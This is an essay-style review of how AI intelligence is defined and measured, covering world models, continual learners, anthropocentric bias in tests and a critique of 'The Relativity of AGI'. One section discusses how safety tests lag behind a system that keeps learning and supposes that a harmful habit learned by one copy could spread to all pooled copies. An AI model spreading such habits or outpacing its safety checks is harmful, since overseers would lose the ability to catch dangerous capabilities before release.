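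World models also accumulate errors. If a system predicts the results of 1,000 actions in a row, using each predicted state to predict the next, its predictions will drift away from what would really happen. The usual remedy is to act for a short time, look at the result and plan again. A language model with tools can do that too, so compounding errors give little reason to prefer one design over the other.

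### World models and AMI Labs

The better argument for world models is that they could reduce the practice a new task requires. A robot that can predict the effect of tilting a jug can simulate several ways of pouring before it tries one. LeCun's preferred design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts visual input into a compact set of numbers and learns to predict those numbers, rather than every pixel, for a part of the scene that is hidden or still to come. Predicting every pixel would include details such as how the light will fall on each drop, which the robot doesn't need in order to tell whether the cup will overflow.

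The idea that world models help AI systems learn quickly is a reasonable hypothesis, but it isn't part of the goal. The SAI paper states that SAI "doesn't dictate a specific architecture". The Animal-AI tests give the hypothesis some support, since Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model, placed far above a general learning program without one. But GPT-6 Astra wrote down its own model of each ARC-AGI-3 game as it played, so a language model can apparently build a world model when it needs one.

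The two types of system also overlap in their design. World Labs, a competitor of LeCun's company, released *Atlas* (2026) in September. Atlas is a world model trained on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes, and like a language model, it generates what comes next from what came before. World Labs reports that Atlas beats the best models built only to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, which is another result in favour of generalist models.

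LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue his own approach at AMI Labs. The company has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In July, LeCun explained to the RAISE conference why he considers language models a dead end. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) covers the talk.

AMI Labs has so far shown more research than products. According to Tech Times, papers from LeCun's circle in late May gave theoretical support to JEPA's training method but also found that current models remain brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president of world models, called this a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) lists partnerships in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even the partners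 and suppliers of such companies sometimes don't know exactly what they are planning. A company less than a year old may have good reasons for silence, but outsiders can't yet compare how fast its systems and language models learn.

The SAI paper also argues for research on a variety of designs, and this argument holds even if world models don't turn out to be the best one. Most of the field works on one family of designs, so researchers could all be stuck with the same weakness. Even if an alternative had only a one-in-five chance of learning much faster, it would be worth funding a few laboratories to test it. The success of language models weakens this argument less than it weakens the compounding-error argument.

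### Other goals for the field

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also puts learning ahead of knowledge, but he proposes a different kind of system. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning throughout their lives. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him describing his alternative as a "super intelligent 15-year-old" who is eager but doesn't know very much. A company would release this system and let it learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

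Sutskever also suggested that copies of the system could learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned, so that one system might come to do every job in the economy. His goal shares the SAI paper's emphasis on learning, but it leads to the single broad system that the paper opposes in its slogan.

Sutskever thinks researchers must find better learning methods before anyone can build adaptable AI. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his history of the field as an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and then research again. He thought models generalised "dramatically worse than people". Models have since learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few moves as people, although people still need far less data over a lifetime. Sutskever expected human-like learners within five to twenty years. The essay *Sutskever refuses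 to answer the Q* objects that he gave no evidence for this forecast and didn't explain how such learners would work.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) reject the search for a single goal in *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement, encourages bad science and hides political choices behind a technical-sounding target. One of their six objections is "generality debt", in which researchers put off deciding what a system is for by saying that it will be general. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, try several approaches to each, and give more people outside computer science a say.

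Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' objection to AGI also applies to SAI. Aiming for a system that can learn any useful task leaves open which tasks are useful, and the SAI paper doesn't define utility. The kind of goal they prefer might be to detect sepsis two hours earlier in small hospitals without causing more false alarms. Doctors could tell whether a project had met that goal, and nurses could object to it if they thought the real problem was understaffing.

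Specific goals also have a drawback, because they direct money to problems that people have already noticed. A hospital programme, for example, would have had no reason to train the models that turned out to be able to design proteins. If skills transfer as widely as the protein results suggest, a broad learner may reach some specific goals sooner than projects aimed at them. Someone would still have to choose those goals, since the learner would be a means to them.

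### Testing a system that keeps learning

Companies now run most safety tests on a finished version of a model. SecureBio, for example, tested a candidate version of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous biological requests switched off to show what the model could do. OpenAI later changed the model, reassessed it and kept the same safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* also describes how the company looks for unsafe patterns across conversations and continues testing its safeguards after release.

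This works reasonably well when changes arrive as separate versions. A system that learned on the job would change between versions, and a test result would go out of date faster the better it was at learning. As a rough guide,

weeks until a retest is due = (danger threshold − score when tested) / points gained per week

Suppose a system scores 35 on a test of dangerous chemistry that has a threshold of 60. If it gains one point a week, it will reach the threshold in 25 weeks, and a test every 13 weeks would give some warning. If it gains five points a week, it will reach the threshold in five weeks, eight weeks before the next test. Real progress would be less steady, which is a reason to test even earlier.

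A low score at release would also be weaker evidence of safety than it is now. Sutskever's 15-year-old might fail the chemistry test only because it hadn't studied chemistry. Testers would need to give the system study material and time to practise, then test it again. If it then scored high, they would have created a dangerous system, so they would have to do this on an isolated copy and delete it afterwards.

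Copies that learn separately require more testing. If a thousand workplaces each trained their own copy, testing every copy once a week would take 52,000 tests a year. Pooling what the copies learn, as Sutskever suggests, would leave only one system to test, but a harmful habit that one copy picked up could then spread to all of them.

The European Union's AI Act already has a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not. This exception suits a medical scanner that adjusts itself to each hospital's equipment, but not a system meant to learn tasks that nobody listed beforehand.

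A company could instead release what a system learns only after the changed version passes a test. Testing would then limit how fast the system could adapt. If it learned a new job in an hour and the tests took a week, users would wait just over a week, and the system would score worse on the SAI paper's measure of speed than a competitor that skipped the tests.

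## What the definitions share and how far each still relies on humans

All the proposed measures of intelligence depend on how well a system succeeds at something, but they differ widely in which resources they count. For instance, a system that learns from very few examples but uses an enormous amount of computing would do well on Chollet's measure and badly on any measure that counted electricity.

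| Definition or test | Basis of the score | Tasks that count | Weighting | Resources counted | Where humans enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAI | Speed of learning | All human tasks, plus useful ones beyond human ability | Not specified | Time | Pass mark, tasks, meaning of "useful" |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Current ability | Tasks based on human ability tests | Ten areas, equally | Speed, as one area | Areas, and a well-educated adult as the standard |
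| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Expected reward | Every computable environment with limited total reward | Simpler environments count for more | None directly, though slow learning can cost reward | Reference machine |
| Adaptation with too little knowledge and time (Wang) | Change through experience | Any task that arrives | No single score | Knowledge, time and memory, all scarce | Main example of intelligence, and usually a machine's first goals |
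| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Skill relative to priors, experience and difficulty | A chosen scope, in practice human tasks | By the value the tester gives each task | Priors and experience | Scope, values and required skill |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Moves relative to a human baseline | Unfamiliar games that at least two people finished | Later levels count for more | Moves | Games and baseline |
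| Search efficiency (Chis-Ciure and Levin) | Cost relative to random search | One problem at a time | None | Time, energy or another cost | Goal and list of possible moves |
| Demand scales (Zhou and colleagues) | Hardest level a system usually passes | Written questions | 18 separate scales | None | Abilities, rubrics and spacing of levels |

### Tasks, scales and goals

These definitions rely on people to choose the tasks, set the scale or decide what a system's goal is. A definition that doesn't need people for one of these often still needs them for another.

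Human performance sets the scale most openly in *ARC-AGI-3*, whose score is officially called Relative Human Action Efficiency. Even without the human baseline, the test would still depend on humans through its choice of games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the tests, describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". People would do badly on a test with the opposite design, such as one that required multiplying two twelve-digit numbers from memory, whatever scale the testers used.

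A definition can also rely on humans less visibly, if it ranks tasks by how hard they are for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people but hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. A scale that ranked tasks by how few people can do them would put grandmaster chess far above crossing a cluttered room. Zhou and colleagues' levels have a little of this problem, because their spacing depends partly on how many people could answer a question.

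Universal intelligence relies least on humans. It includes every computable environment, so nobody picks the tasks, and its scale doesn't use human scores. Nobody picks a single goal either, because for every environment that rewards an action, there is another that punishes it. But someone has to choose the reference machine, which determines how much weight each of these opposite goals gets. Anyone testing a real fly must also judge what the fly wants in order to choose a reward, such as sugar.

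Search efficiency requires neither human tasks nor a human scale, since it compares an organism's performance with chance. But a researcher still has to name the state the organism is trying to reach, as with the two-headed flatworms.

### Reading goals into behaviour

The need for a goal supports an argument that no definition can leave people out completely. Observers see only what a system does, so they have to decide what its behaviour was for before they can call it intelligent. So far, only humans make such judgements.

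The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from its physical parts, from what its designer built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it would make sense for it to have. He called the last the intentional stance. Nobody could predict a chess engine's next move from the currents in its chips, but anyone who assumes it wants to win can rule out most bad moves. On this view, we are justified in treating something as an agent when doing so helps us predict or explain what it does.

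Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this idea in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that an observer can judge whether a system has each property only after making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Together, these four choices make up a reference frame.

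Goals are the clearest case. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a rock rolling downhill fits the goal of reaching the bottom. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, because no action then earns more than another. To exclude such goals, researchers have to add a principle, such as preferring simpler explanations of behaviour.

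Intelligence can be hard to measure from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour can be a clever way to pursue one goal or a clumsy way to pursue another. A robot that circles a table without touching the cup on it could be failing to fetch the cup or successfully guarding the table, and its movements alone may not show which.

Measuring adaptability still relies on people to decide what counts as adapting and what counts as part of the system. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input is adaptive if any change of output in response to a new input counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule that links inputs to outputs. The choice of what to include in the system also affects scores, since Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its memory features counted as part of it.

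Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and don't offer a formal proof or a precise definition of a frame. They show that more than one frame is usually available, but not that the choice between them is arbitrary. Saying that a chess engine wants to win lets us predict a great deal about it, while saying that a rock has the goal of reaching the bottom adds nothing to what gravity already lets us predict. Abel and colleagues accept that predictive power could be a principle for choosing frames, but leave comparing such principles to later work.

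Other researchers look for a sign of agency inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent must transform the information it receives irreversibly, and that this transformation must be able to change over time. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is reversible, but sorting temperatures into "warm" and "cold" is not, because the label doesn't reveal the original number. An ordinary thermostat sorts temperatures this way by a fixed rule, so it would presumably fail the test. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It could rule out some supposed agents without relying on an observer's opinion of their goals, but it wouldn't identify the goal of a system that passed.

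### A chosen frame need not be a human one

A good reply to the argument is that people can choose the frame of reference for a measurement without making humans the standard. People chose the metre, but a table's length in metres doesn't depend on how tall people are. Likewise, counting the bottles a delivery robot breaks doesn't require a human score for comparison.

The comparison with length understates the problem, because changing the goal or the reference machine can reverse a ranking of systems. Switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so the longer of two tables stays longer.

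Speed is a closer comparison, because which of two cars is faster can depend on the frame of reference. If one car travels at 100 km/h and another at 60, the first is faster as seen from the roadside. Seen from a train moving in the same direction at 90 km/h, the first car moves forward at 10 km/h and the second moves backward at 30, so the second is faster. Neither frame is especially human. Physics has a formula for converting a result from one frame to another, but the study of intelligence doesn't, so someone who knows how well a robot delivers bottles can't calculate how well it would guard a table.

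The observer who chooses the goal needn't be human either. Suppose a program has a record of 1,000 moves by an animal, each in one of four directions. Listing them takes 2,000 bits. If the rule "go to the nearest food" takes 100 bits to write and predicts all but 20 moves, the program can store the rule and the exceptions instead. Each exception needs about 10 bits for its place in the record and 2 for its direction, so the total is

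100 + 20 × 12 = 340 bits

The goal shortens the record by more than 80%, which is a reason to accept the goal whatever a person thinks of the animal. The length of the rule depends on the programming language, but with a long enough record, the saving would exceed the extra code needed to translate from any other language. Simplicity may still not settle every case. An animal that walks away from food may be bad at finding it or may not want it, and the title of a 2018 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann calls simplicity "insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents".

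The difficulty is smaller for most tests of machines, because the tester can state the goal in the instructions. It is greatest for cells, animals and machines that receive no instructions.

Any definition of intelligence also starts from people's existing idea of it. A definition based on 100-metre running time would be exact, but it wouldn't describe what people mean by intelligence. Chen complains that existing definitions are anthropocentric, but still wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing when comparing two AI agents as when comparing two people. Otherwise, he argues, researchers would be using one word for two concepts.

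A scientific definition of intelligence could start from comparisons between people and later depart from some of them. Chen borrows an analogy from Carnap, who observed that the everyday word "fish" once covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded them, because the narrower concept was more useful for stating general facts.

### Mistakes in judging other minds

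Even a definition that doesn't mention humans can give poor results if the people applying it judge machines unfairly. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes one such mistake, which he calls anthropofabulation. It means judging other minds against an exaggerated view of human performance. People who make this mistake build a human level of ability into the meaning of a psychological term and also overestimate that level.

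Buckner's original example is whether animals understand what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees often respond correctly to what another chimpanzee can see when they are competing, but mostly not when they need to cooperate. Sceptics reply that real understanding of other minds must work across very different situations, yet some of them concede that adult humans rarely use such a general ability in everyday life. Buckner, following David Hume, recommends applying the same standard to people and animals.

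Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, finds the same mistake in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, though common sense might count them as one example. The brain may also replay these views during sleep, so Buckner thinks tens of thousands would be a fairer count.

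His correction is reasonable, but it doesn't close every gap in experience between machines and humans. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played more than 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. Each of Lee's games would have to count as at least 2,000 to make the totals equal. Neighbouring views of a toy are nearly identical, so they add much less information than the same number of views of different toys. Chollet's measure counts only relevant new information as experience, so near-duplicates would count for less for both humans and machines.

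*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two further errors. The first, called auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something else in the test may have caused it. For example, a tester can ask a language model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English. A more direct method is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the direct method often gave better results, because a model can follow a grammatical rule without being good at answering questions about grammar.

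The other error, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing an ability because a machine exercises it differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can add if it has learned a method that works for new numbers, even if people don't use that method. A table of memorised sums would be different, because it would fail on any sum it didn't contain.

Testers could abuse the idea of auxiliary causes to excuse any failure, so they need evidence that the supposed cause matters. The best evidence comes from removing that cause. In one study, people had beaten language models at complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. In a less clear case, models did worse on letter puzzles that used a rearranged alphabet, and researchers disagree about whether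 the models couldn't reason by analogy or just couldn't count along the new alphabet.

Human tests can also make machines look more capable than they are. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that a test may measure an ability well in people but rest on assumptions that don't hold for a system that memorises far more text or exploits accidental clues. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, list the use of human tests as one of five human-centred assumptions that may hold back research on language models.

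Testers can still compare machines with people. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities, because researchers know those best. They object only to the view that a machine must have an ability in its human form to have it at all.

### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

Angshul Majumdar's paper *The Relativity of AGI* removes humans from the definition but makes every claim depend on a choice of tasks. A system can count as an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that says how likely each one is, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. It must then meet nine conditions, including learning new tasks, using tools and staying within constraints. The condition for breadth is

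P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks the system may fail.

Suppose an assistant passes 98% of office tasks and 40% of household tasks, and δ is 5%. It meets the condition if all the tasks are office work, but not if half are household tasks, because it then passes only 69%. The paper is right that "this system is an AGI" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the tasks. It is also right that a guarantee covering every possible distribution is only as good as the system's result on its worst task, since one possible distribution contains only that task.

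Several of the paper's other conclusions are stronger than its proofs support. For example, it states that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, but the proof adds tasks the system fails until the share of failed tasks in the mix exceeds δ, the allowed failure rate. If a system fails 1% of tasks and is allowed to fail 5%, tasks it can't do would have to replace about 4% of the mix before it lost that status.

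A theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. According to the theorem, a system isn't robust if some disturbance, such as rewording the questions, harms its performance on any share of tasks, however small. This is true only if the definition allows no failures. If the definition allows harm to 5% of tasks and the disturbance harms 1%, the system still meets the condition.

The paper also proves a limit on how far practice results can mislead:

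expected gap between practice and new tasks ≤ √(2I / n)

Here n is the number of practice tasks and I measures how much information about them the trained system contains. With I = 50 and n = 10,000, the expected gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper presents this as a limit on transfer, but it also means that testers can trust practice scores more as the number of tasks grows, provided I grows more slowly than n.

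According to another theorem, no finite number of tests can settle whether a system is an AGI for every possible distribution of tasks. The proof assumes that testing cannot distinguish a distribution without a certain failed task from one where that task makes up more than δ of the mix. But if the task makes up 10% of the mix, a tester who draws 100 tasks at random has only about one chance in 38,000 of missing it. Testing is hard only when the failure rate is close to δ. For example, distinguishing a failure rate of 4.9% from one of 5.1% with 95% reliability would take well over 100,000 tasks.

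The most ambitious result is that no program can certify AGI correctly in every case. It relies on Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide for every program, from its code, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. The paper's agents have limited budgets, so a tester can run one on a finite list of tasks, wait for it to finish and count the passes. The tester can also estimate the result for an endless supply of tasks, though an exact answer may still be out of reach.

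For the same reason, the theorem doesn't rule out AI systems that improve themselves by testing their successors. It would affect only a scheme that needed a perfect check for every possible successor.

A company could publish the source of its tasks, the pass mark and the budget, then let an outsider draw tasks the system hasn't seen. If the system passed all of 300 randomly drawn tasks, the tester could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of tasks from that source. Forecasts can be equally specific. Khoja's forecast about scores on *A Definition of AGI* names both a test and a threshold, so it avoids the paper's objection that AGI timelines are category errors when they don't specify the tasks.
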